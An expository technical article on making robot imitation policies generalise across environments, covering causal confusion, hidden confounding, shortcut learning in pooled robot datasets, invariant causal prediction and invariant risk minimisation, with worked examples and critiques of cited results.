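# Invariant learning, causal inference and distributionally robust optimisation for robot policies that generalise

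## Policies, environments and causal models

Researchers use invariant learning, causal inference and distributionally robust optimisation to address the same problem in machine learning, which is that models often perform worse on data that differ from their training data. Robots face this problem constantly, because an arm trained in a laboratory, in simulation or in a few homes will later work under different lighting, on different counters, with different objects and with worn motors. Each theory provides a different way to train models for such changes, and its theorems hold only under stated assumptions.

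### The cup task

For example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might have to pick up a cup from a kitchen counter in many different kitchens. Several times a second, the robot receives an observation $o_t$, which consists of a camera image and its joint angles, and responds with an action $a_t$, a small movement of the gripper. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps observations to actions.

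The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions; the reward function $R$ scores each step; the transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state; and $p(s_0)$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the cup, the state includes the cup's position, its weight and how slippery its glaze is, and the reward might be 1 when the cup leaves the counter and 0 otherwise. No camera shows the weight directly, so the model also needs an observation function $\phi$ that turns the state into what the sensors deliver, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision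 process.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This is slow on a physical arm. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), methods that learn without a model of the dynamics often need a very large number of trials, learn one task at a time, and struggle when rewards are rare. An arm whose only reward comes when the cup leaves the counter may move unproductively for a long time before it learns anything.

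Behaviour cloning avoids the trials. A person steers the arm by remote control, a computer records the pairs $(o_t, a_t)$, and ordinary supervised learning fits a policy that gives the recorded actions high probability:

$$\min_\pi \; -\sum_{(o_t,a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t).$$

Several actions may suit the same observation, a complication that *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) covers. A person can grasp a mug by the handle or by the rim, but the average of those two grasps may miss the mug. Many recent policies therefore learn a distribution over short sequences of actions instead of a single best action.

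### Environments and worst-case risk

An environment $e$ is one set of conditions under which data are generated, such as one kitchen with its particular lamp, counter and cups. Kirk and colleagues call this a "context", which is sampled at the start of an episode and stays fixed until it ends. The context can affect the starting states, the observation function, the transitions and the reward.

The risk $R^e(\pi)$ is the policy's expected loss in environment $e$. In behaviour cloning, the loss measures the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. In reinforcement learning, the risk can be defined as the negative expected return. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all training environments and minimises the average loss. This average can hide poor performance in one environment. Suppose that 900 demonstrations come from one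 kitchen and 100 from another, and that a policy has a risk of 0.01 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Its pooled risk is only 0.059, even though the policy is close to useless in the second kitchen.

The worst-case risk is the largest risk over a stated set of environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set the goal as

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(\pi),$$

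where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ and also every related environment that the model has never seen. They mean "every" generously, and give as an example an environment with the Sun switched off. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, state the same goal for robots in terms of reward: maximise the lowest expected reward over all environments.

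This differs from keeping the gap between training and test performance small. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

### Why the goal needs an assumption

No policy can reach this goal without further assumptions, as a small example shows. Suppose that two unseen kitchens produce exactly the same image. In one, the correct action is to move the gripper 1 cm to the left. In the other, the camera mirrors the picture, and the correct action is to move it 1 cm to the right. Let the policy output a number $f$, with $-1$ for the left move and $+1$ for the right, and let the loss be the squared error. The worst-case loss over the two kitchens is the larger of $(f-1)^2$ and $(f+1)^2$. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 only at $f=0$, where the arm stands still. More demonstrations from the training kitchens do not lower this minimum. A policy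 with memory might notice the mirroring after one wrong move, but only if its training had prepared it for mirrored cameras.

Kirk and colleagues argue informally for the same conclusion, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes it as established that no method generalises to arbitrary test environments. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a more formal version for classifiers that output a set of candidate labels. With no restriction on the environments, the relevant measure of complexity (the VC dimension) is infinite, and the standard argument for generalising from seen to unseen environments fails. If the environments share enough structure, a finite number of them suffices for linear predictors, and that number grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ as the tolerated error $\epsilon$ shrinks. A thousand demonstrations in one kitchen count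 as only one environment towards that number.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that similarity between the kitchens is not always enough for generalisation. They studied families of Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, in which the reward for any step differs between members by at most $\xi_r$ and the transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$. Over $H$ steps, the value of a policy then differs between two members by at most $(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})H$, on a scale where the best possible total reward is 1. If both differences are far below $1/H$, a policy that works in one member works in all of them.

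This reassurance disappears when the differences are on the order of $1/H$. Malik, Li and Ravikumar constructed families in which every member is easy to solve alone and a single policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. Even so, any algorithm needs on the order of $\min(|A|^H, 2^d)$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action, to find a policy that does nearly as well on average as the best linear one. With two actions, 100 steps and at least 100 features, that is about $10^{30}$ queries. The families are artificial trees, and the proof gives no reason to think that kitchens resemble them, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but not success in practice. Still, it holds even for average performance, which is an easier target than worst-case performance.

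The positive result requires a stronger assumption, that one policy is near-optimal from every state in every environment, not only from the start. For the arm, this means that the shared policy can also recover from a bump in every kitchen. The proof also assumes that transitions are deterministic and identical across environments, which isn't true of any set of real kitchens.

### Structural causal models

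So some assumption has to connect the kitchens that the robot has seen with those it has not. Causal models supply a language for stating one. A structural causal model is a list of assignments, one for each variable,

$$x_j := f_j(\mathrm{Pa}(x_j), \eta_j),$$

in which $\mathrm{Pa}(x_j)$ are the direct causes of $x_j$ and the $\eta_j$ are independent noise terms. An arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which must contain no cycles.

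For the cup task, three variables are enough. Let $X_1$ be the cup's position along the counter, $Y$ the grasp point that the demonstrator chooses at the start of the reach, and $X_2$ the position of the arm's shadow in an image from halfway through the reach. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, with assignments

$$X_1 := \eta_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + \eta_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + \eta_2.$$

The policy has to predict $Y$ from that halfway image, which shows both the cup and the shadow. The equations come from a worked example by Arjovsky and colleagues, with kitchen objects in place of abstract variables. As in their example, let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_Y$ have the same variance, 10 cm² in one training kitchen and 20 cm² in the other, and let $\eta_2$ have variance 1 cm² in both.

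Predicting from the cup's position alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both kitchens, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20. Predicting from both the cup's position and the shadow gives the shadow a weight of 10/11 in one kitchen and 20/21 in the other, with errors below 1. The errors are lower because the shadow contains information about the demonstrator's imprecision, which the cup's position does not. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two kitchens therefore puts a weight of 15/16 on the shadow and 1/16 on the cup's position.

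If someone moves the lamp so that every shadow shifts by 50 cm, the ERM policy reaches about 47 cm to the side of the cup, while the policy that uses only the cup's position is unaffected. Because the set of all environments allows arbitrarily large shadow shifts, the rule with weight 1 on the cup and 0 on the shadow is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk. The shadow is a spurious feature because it predicts the target in training, but its relation to the target changes between environments.

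Moving the lamp is an intervention, a change to one or more assignments that leaves the others unchanged. An intervention may fix a variable at a constant, or it may alter the function or the noise. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) calls the first kind hard and the second soft. Setting a variable is different from observing it. A shadow far to the left is evidence of a grasp to the left, but pushing the lamp until the shadow falls to the left does not move the grasp. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu et al., 2025) uses the standard notation, $P(Y \mid X_2 = x)$ for observing and $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_2 = x))$ for setting.

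What licenses the conclusion about the lamp is the modularity principle: the mechanism that produces a variable stays fixed when other mechanisms change. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives it as a formula. After an intervention on $x_i$, the joint distribution becomes

$$\tilde{p}(x_i \mid \widetilde{\mathrm{Pa}}_i)\prod_{j \neq i} p(x_j \mid \mathrm{Pa}_j),$$

with a new factor for $x_i$ and the old factor for everything else. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the principle with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude is close to the same, because the physics is. Factor the data the other way round, into temperature and then altitude given temperature, and the stable part disappears.

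Sonar and colleagues state the link to invariance as an equivalence: a set of variables is the set of direct causes of $y$ if and only if the distribution of $y$ given those variables stays the same under every intervention that leaves $y$'s own assignment alone. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. Adding an irrelevant variable, such as the colour of the wallpaper, would preserve the invariance, so one has to ask for the smallest such set. The link is still useful in practice because one can look for this invariance by comparing kitchens.

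The principle has two limits. First, the intervention must leave the target's mechanism largely unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in $Y$ to vary within a finite range, but the expected value of $Y$ given its causes has to stay the same. If a new household wants its cups held 5 cm further along, invariance in the old data will not reveal it. Second, modularity can fail. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats it as an approximation that breaks when one mechanism adapts to a change in another. Human demonstrators adapt all the time. In a dim kitchen, a person may well aim for the near side of the cup to be safe, in which case moving the lamp changes how $Y$ comes about as well as where the shadow falls.

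### Three kinds of shift

The lamp changes what the robot sees, so the decision process has a different observation function $\phi$. The physics does not change, so the right action for a given arrangement of arm and cup stays the same. A new layout often affects the policy in a similar way, by producing images unlike those in training.

A shift in the dynamics, such as a slicker glaze, a heavier cup or a worn gearbox, changes the transition function $T$. The right action may then change too, since a grip that held the old cup can drop the new one. Ignoring a spurious feature does not solve this problem. Shifts in observations and dynamics often occur together. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, weather and light change the observations, and the road surface changes the transitions. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that moving from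 simulation to a real robot can also change the dynamics, the images or both.

The remaining kind of shift can occur even in the same kitchen. A cloned policy learns from the states that the demonstrator visited, but once in control it visits the states that its own actions lead to. A small error carries the gripper off the demonstrated path, where the policy has fewer examples and errs more. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error on the expert's states, which training minimises, from the error along the robot's own trajectory, which determines whether it picks up the cup. In bad cases, the ratio of the second to the first grows exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grew by 5% at each step would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

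*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that an imitation policy's errors can grow exponentially even when the dynamics are stable. It also finds that expert data with good coverage avoid this problem, even under unstable dynamics. Another remedy is to let the policy act and collect corrections in the states it reaches. Both remedies change which states the data cover, and a policy may need them even in the environment where it was trained.

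When a robot is moved to a new kitchen, each method relies on a different assumption about how the new environment relates to those seen in training. Invariant risk minimisation assumes that some representation of the observations has the same best predictor in seen and unseen environments. Causal representation learning assumes that the new environment changes only a few of the mechanisms that produce the observations. Distributionally robust optimisation assumes that the new environment's distribution lies within a set that the designer specifies in advance.

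## Causal confusion, hidden causes and shortcuts in imitation

A cloned policy can match an expert's recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail once it controls the robot. One reason is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on traces of past actions instead of what the expert responded to. In the cup task, the arm's shadow misled the policy because the shadow was an effect of the demonstrator's choice of grasp. Hidden confounding causes similar failures when the demonstrator acted on something that the robot's sensors miss and that also affects success. So does shortcut learning, in which the policy relies on a feature, such as the camera angle, that correlates with the task only because of how people collected the training data.

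A policy with causal confusion can fail even in the kitchen where its demonstrations were recorded, because the traces of past actions it relies on now come from its own actions instead of the expert's. A shortcut may cause no harm until the robot has to perform a familiar task with a new camera angle. Under hidden confounding, the observations may contain too little information for any policy to match the expert.

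### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two policies learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both policies reach a low training loss, but only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

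The loss is low because the rule "brake if the light is on" is rarely wrong in the recordings. If a recording of 1,000 frames contains one stop of 30 frames, the rule is wrong in only two frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. That is an error rate of 0.2%. On the road, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes.

The same thing can happen wherever consecutive actions tend to be similar. The previous state and action, $Z^t = (X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$, influence everything in the current observation $X^t$, and in the demonstrations they also predict the expert's next action $A^t$. Any input that even partly reveals $A^{t-1}$ therefore lowers the training loss. Once the policy is in control, $A^{t-1}$ is the policy's own action and no longer indicates what the expert would do. Each extra sensor or longer history may reveal more about $A^{t-1}$, so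 more information can make a policy worse.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the observation. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward in play. They also cite results from Wang and others in the video game GTA V, where a driving policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989) but covered about half the distance (145 against 269). It averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although that difference is small compared with the spread between runs.

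More demonstrations of the same kind help slowly, if at all. The policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed completely. In the driving example, the frames where braking begins show that the driver is responding to the pedestrian rather than the light, because the pedestrian is in view and the light is still off. Doubling the amount of driving doubles the number of these frames, but they remain the same small fraction of the data.

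*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies misled by their previous action, which they can recover from past observations. Its method can work from recordings alone because the misleading input is known in advance. When the misleading inputs are unknown, a method also has to identify them.

### Training a policy for every causal graph

De Haan and colleagues assume that each of the $n$ observed variables either causes the expert's action or does not. That gives $2^n$ possible graphs, each of which a vector $G$ of zeros and ones can represent. A single network learns a policy for all of them:

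$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets the excluded variables to zero, and the second input indicates which variables those are. Each training step draws $G$ at random, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from many subsets of the observation. If the observation contained only a pedestrian and a brake light, the network would learn four policies: one that uses both variables, one that uses neither, and one for each variable alone.

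The demonstrations cannot determine which policy is right, because the one that uses the brake light also fits them, so the next stage tests the policies by running them. The algorithm samples a graph with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w, G\rangle$, runs $\pi_G$ for an episode, records the total reward, and refits the weights $w$ by linear regression on all the results so far. After a fixed number of rounds it returns the most probable graph. The linear form needs only $n$ weights, one per variable, whereas scoring every graph separately would need $2^n$ scores. If running untested policies is acceptable but no reward is available, an expert can instead label the states on which the policies disagree most.

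De Haan and colleagues show why the usual statistical test fails to find the causes from the recordings, although it would take less effort. The test counts a variable as a cause if the variable adds information about the action once $Z^t$ is known. In MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given $Z^t$, all three fell below 0.03 bits. The previous state and action almost fully determine the present state in this task, so even a true cause adds almost no information.

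In two small simulations, MountainCar and Hopper (a one-legged robot), the search found the true causes. After tens of episodes, its policy earned nearly as much reward as one without the added nuisance variable. A competing method that matches whole trajectories needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Using expert labels also identified the right variables in these two tasks but did not help in the Atari games.

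The method requires disentangled variables, meaning that no single variable mixes a cause with a nuisance. For images, de Haan and colleagues first trained an autoencoder to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. To test how much disentanglement matters, they used a random rotation to mix the MountainCar variables together. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert labels.

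In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that masks nuisance variables without using a reward or querying the expert. It relies on the experimenter being able to choose the state in which an episode starts, which is usually possible. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never masks a variable that influences the expert, although it may leave some nuisance variables in. It too needs disentangled variables, and they demonstrated it only on two simple control systems.

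### The search on simulated ALOHA arms

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the same search to a robot manipulation policy. They started from the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts 100 actions at a time, and masked its input image features. In their simulation of the two-armed ALOHA robot, the right arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the left arm. The researchers kept six other cubes in fixed places during training and removed them for the test.

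With the six cubes present, ACT completed 89% of transfers, and the new version, Causal-ACT, completed 96%. The table gives the success rates after the cubes were removed, averaged over three training runs with 50 test episodes each.

| Policy | Touched | Lifted | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ACT, trained with six cubes of varying colour and position | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
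| ACT, trained with one to six varying cubes, all numbers equally likely | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Causal-ACT, mask from the search | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Causal confusion is a doubtful explanation for the large rise from 0.23 to 0.82. A simpler one is that a nearly empty table was unlike anything in ACT's training data, and more demonstrations with the same six cubes would not have changed that. These cubes never moved in training, so they carried no information about what to do, except when an arm hid one from the camera. If ACT had depended on their particular colours and positions, varying these should have helped a great deal, but success rose only to 0.34. It reached 0.91 when training included scenes with few cubes.

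Random masking alone brought success to 0.48, so part of the gain comes from training with missing features. The rest comes from the search, but it is unclear how. The search tried 50 masks, and 50 rewards cannot determine a separate weight for each of the mask's $512 \times 15 \times 20 = 153{,}600$ entries. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the six cubes were on the table during the search. If they were, a policy that relied on them would have earned full reward. If they were not, Causal-ACT was trained with feedback from the test scene that plain ACT never had.

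Chen and colleagues also argue that the variables need not be disentangled. They prove that the causal model is "uniquely solvable" for the action, meaning that the action has exactly one value once its direct causes and the noise are fixed, even if the observed variables influence one another in cycles. This follows from an existing lemma that requires only that the action does not directly cause itself.

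The result guarantees that there is a well-defined function to learn, but not that a search over masks will find it. Suppose that one image feature responds to both the red cube and a distractor. A mask cannot remove the distractor's influence without also losing information about the red cube. The proof does not address this problem, and de Haan and colleagues' results with rotated variables show that it can lower reward.

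### Hidden confounding

In the examples so far, the robot's observations contained the information the expert acted on. But a demonstrator standing beside the counter may notice a crack on the far side of the cup, hidden from the robot's camera, and choose the grasp accordingly. A missing observation does not always cause this problem. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues distinguish ordinary partial observability from hidden confounding, in which an unobserved variable influences both the recorded action and its outcome.

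Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when imitation can succeed despite such variables. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the reward, which nobody records. They call the expert's performance imitable if the distribution of the observed variables is enough to compute a policy $\pi$ with

$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every structural causal model that has the given graph. The policy has to match the expert's distribution of rewards, but it need not match each action.

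Deleting every arrow out of $X$ removes the effects of the action itself from the graph. The expert is imitable if and only if some set $\mathbf{Z}$ of the policy's inputs blocks every remaining path between $X$ and $Y$. The imitating policy is then $P(x \mid \mathbf{z})$. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable through which the path passes as a chain ($\to V \to$) or a fork ($\leftarrow V \to$). A variable where two arrows on the path meet ($\to V \leftarrow$) blocks the path by itself, unless the set includes that variable or one of its effects.

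Their example of a graph without such a set uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. A driver chooses an acceleration $X$ based on the positions and speeds $Z$ and on the tail light $L$ of the car in front. The drone records $Z$ but not $L$. Since $L$ also affects the reward $Y$, the path $X \leftarrow L \to Y$ is open, and no recorded variable lies on it.

To see how much this can cost, let every variable be 0 or 1, and let $\oplus$ give 1 when its two inputs differ. With $Z$ and $U$ as independent fair coin flips, set

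$$L := Z \oplus U, \qquad X := Z \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y := X \oplus Z \oplus L.$$

Substituting $X$ into the last equation gives $Y = 1$ every time, so the driver is perfect. But $X$ also equals $\neg U$, and $Z$ contains no information about $U$. A policy that reproduces $P(x \mid z)$ exactly will therefore guess, earning an average reward of 0.5, and no other policy based on $Z$ does better.

Without the arrow from $L$ to $Y$, the tail light still influences the driver but affects the reward only through the driver's action. The remaining paths are $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$ and $X \leftarrow L \leftarrow Z \to Y$, and $Z$ blocks both. The policy $P(x \mid z)$ then matches the driver's reward distribution, even though the light is still not an input.

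An imitator can also manage without the expert's sensors if it observes the causes of the signal it is missing. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), a driver reacts to car horns, which the learner cannot hear. The horns depend on the cars in front, behind and to the side. A learner with cameras in all three directions can work out what the driver would do and get a perfect score. Without the side camera, its score falls to 0.5.

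Extra inputs can do harm here too. In a simulated version of the motorway task, Zhang and colleagues added as an input the braking of a car on the left, which depends on the hidden tail light and on the weather. The weather also affects the reward, so conditioning on the braking opens a previously blocked path from action to reward. The summed absolute difference from the expert's reward distribution was 0.0018 for the policy that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for the policy that used both inputs. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives a rule for choosing inputs. If any suitable set exists, the available inputs that directly or indirectly cause the action or the reward form one. This rule excludes the left car's braking.

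Checking each action separately is not enough when a robot acts many times in a row. Kumor and colleagues construct a case with two hidden coin flips, $U_1$ and $U_2$. The expert sets $X_1 := U_1$, then observes $Z := U_1 \oplus U_2$ and sets $X_2 := Z$. The reward is $\neg(X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus U_2)$, which is always 1 because each coin flip appears twice and cancels. The imitator cannot see $U_1$, so its first action no longer cancels $U_1$ and the average reward drops to 0.5. This graph nevertheless passes a standard test for sequences of actions. The correct test works backwards from the last action. It replaces the expert's last action with the imitator's, redraws the graph, and then checks the action before it.

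If the graph fails the test, collecting more demonstrations does not solve hidden confounding, because in some models with that graph the imitator does worse than the expert even with unlimited data. Occasionally the probabilities in the data make imitation possible even though the graph alone rules it out. If the action affects the reward only through an observed variable, it may be possible to find a policy that reproduces that variable's distribution in the demonstrations. Otherwise the robot needs another sensor, or demonstrators who can use only what the robot observes. All of this requires a correct causal graph, and nobody has one for an environment like a cluttered kitchen.

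### Shortcuts in mixed datasets

Large robot policies learn from data pooled from many laboratories. The best-known collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave three policies trained on this collection the instruction to put a spoon on a towel, in a simulated scene from one part of the collection. All three kept trying to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another part.

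Xing and colleagues trace such errors to the composition of the data. The right action depends on factors $u$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and not on factors $v$, such as the viewpoint. A policy can learn a shortcut when $u$ and $v$ are correlated in the training data. They can be correlated across the whole dataset even if each laboratory varies them independently, because laboratories differ in both their tasks and their cameras.

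To measure this, they converted the first image of each episode into a feature vector of length 1 and defined the diversity of a sub-dataset $D_i$ as

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x' \sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\|x-x'\|^2}\right]}.$$

The expectation is the average similarity of two randomly chosen images, and with a larger $t$, only near-duplicates count as similar. If all images are identical, the diversity is 1. A second measure, disparity, is the same quantity for pairs of images from different sub-datasets. The 27 sub-datasets examined were far less visually diverse than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which was designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one sub-dataset.

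Two propositions connect these properties to shortcuts. For two equally large sub-datasets that share neither tasks nor viewpoints, the normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$ is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within each sub-dataset, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint each, $C = 0$ and $\bar I = 1$, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally likely tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and $\bar I$ falls to 1/3. Diversity only dilutes the correlation, however. The unnormalised mutual information stays at exactly 1 bit, because any viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from.

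The other proposition gives an upper bound on $\bar I$ that shrinks to zero as the sub-datasets share more of their tasks and viewpoints, reaching zero when they share them all. As stated, it is too strong. Suppose one laboratory uses cups in 90% of its episodes and the left camera in 90%, independently, while another uses each in 10%. The laboratories share every object and camera, so the bound is zero, but $\bar I$ is about 0.32. The proof works if both laboratories use the shared objects and cameras equally often. Sharing a few examples therefore protects less than the proposition suggests.

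In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on pairs of sub-datasets and then swapped the viewpoints. One was $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model (a large policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions) already trained on extensive robot data. Wider viewpoint ranges within each sub-dataset, and smaller gaps between them, reduced the shortcuts in all three policies. The experimenters chose the ranges to capture the point where behaviour changes, so the results do not show how large the effect is in a typical dataset. Adding viewpoints was harmful when each task had a separate one. Going from two viewpoints to ten in this way reduced one policy's success under the swap to zero.

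They repeated the test on a real arm. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were always on the table. With the cameras swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials, and people who watched the videos gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 means it always did the task paired with that camera in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75% and lowered the score to 0. Using computer-generated views from the other camera gave 55% success and a score of 0.15. Each condition had only 10 trials, and they ran no comparison with equally many extra demonstrations of the original pairings.

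More data of the same kind should not help, because repeating the same pairings leaves the correlation between $u$ and $v$ unchanged. Adding laboratories that share no tasks or viewpoints can strengthen the correlation. If each of $m$ equally large sub-datasets has $h$ bits of variety in its tasks and $h$ bits in its viewpoints, the first proposition's calculation extends to $\bar I = \log_2 m / (\log_2 m + h)$. For $h = 2$, this rises from 0.33 with two sub-datasets to 0.70 with 27. This agrees with Xing and colleagues' warning that adding similarly fragmented data can harm generalisation. However, they have not tested their remedies on the full collection or identified which shortcuts policies trained on it use.

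## Invariant risk minimisation and its guarantee

Collecting new demonstrations to break a misleading correlation is expensive. Invariant learning instead uses existing demonstrations and a record of where each one came from. If the relationship between an input and the expert's action differs between laboratories, a method that keeps each laboratory's data separate can detect the difference, while pooling the data hides it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies this approach to neural networks. It grew out of invariant causal prediction, an older statistical procedure that works on measured variables instead of images.

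### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some subset $S^*$ of the measured variables predicts the target in the same way everywhere:

$$Y^e = X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e,$$

where $\gamma^*$ is non-zero only for the variables in $S^*$, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment $e$. The inputs $X^e$ may have any distribution. In a linear structural causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as no environment intervenes on $Y$ itself.

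The procedure fits a linear regression on each subset of the variables and tests, at a chosen significance level $\alpha$, whether the coefficients and residuals agree across environments. It returns the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

As an example, let $X_1$ be an object's weight, $Y$ the force with which an expert grips it, and $X_2$ a reading from the gripper's motor taken just afterwards, each measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 10, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Two laboratories differ only in the variance of their objects' weights, which is 10 in laboratory A and 20 in laboratory B. With enough data, the tests give these results.

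| Inputs | Best rule and error in A | Best rule and error in B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 20 | 0, error 30 | Fails |
| Weight | $X_1$, error 10 | $X_1$, error 10 | Passes |
| Motor | $0.95X_2$, error 0.95 | $0.97X_2$, error 0.97 | Fails |
| Weight and motor | $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$, error 0.91 | $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$, error 0.91 | Passes |

The rule that uses both inputs passes because the motor works the same way in both laboratories. It would fail if someone replaced the motor. Only the weight appears in both subsets that passed, so the procedure correctly returns the weight. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, when the environments differ enough, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects.

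Peters and colleagues prove that the returned set $\hat S$ satisfies $P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \geq 1-\alpha$. This follows because the test rejects the true set $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and whenever $S^*$ passes, the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. The guarantee holds for any number of environments, but the returned set may be empty, and with a single environment it almost always is. A separate intervention on every variable except $Y$ is sufficient for finding all the causes. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that with too few interventions, the returned set can easily be empty.

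The search is also slow, since 20 variables have about a million subsets. Discarding irrelevant variables beforehand helps, but Gu and colleagues show that deciding whether any subset gives the same non-zero regression in every environment is NP-hard, even with only two environments and exactly known covariances. This means no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

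A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has $2^{4096}$ subsets of pixels, or about $10^{1233}$. Even if a computer could search them all, the method would fail because the causes are not pixels. The cup occupies different pixels whenever it moves, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the right grasp. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the things in front of the camera, so a method for images has to learn the relevant variables instead of selecting them from a list.

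### The IRM objective

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the observation into features, and a final layer $w$ turns the features into a prediction, written $w \circ \Phi$. The representation yields an invariant predictor if one and the same $w$ is optimal on those features in every environment. Among all such pairs, IRM looks for the one with the lowest total training loss:

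$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi) = \min_{w'} R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ in each training environment } e.$$

Without the constraint, IRM is ERM with equal weight on each environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best unrestricted final layer returns the average target given the features. The constraint then means that $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h]$ is the same in every environment where the feature value $h$ occurs.

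Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of the errors to match across environments, whereas IRM requires only their average to match. An expert who grips less steadily in one laboratory than in another violates the stricter condition but not IRM's. IRM also allows the features to be distributed differently, so one laboratory may handle heavier objects than another. Methods that force the features to have the same distribution everywhere would then have to discard weight as a feature, even though it is the cause.

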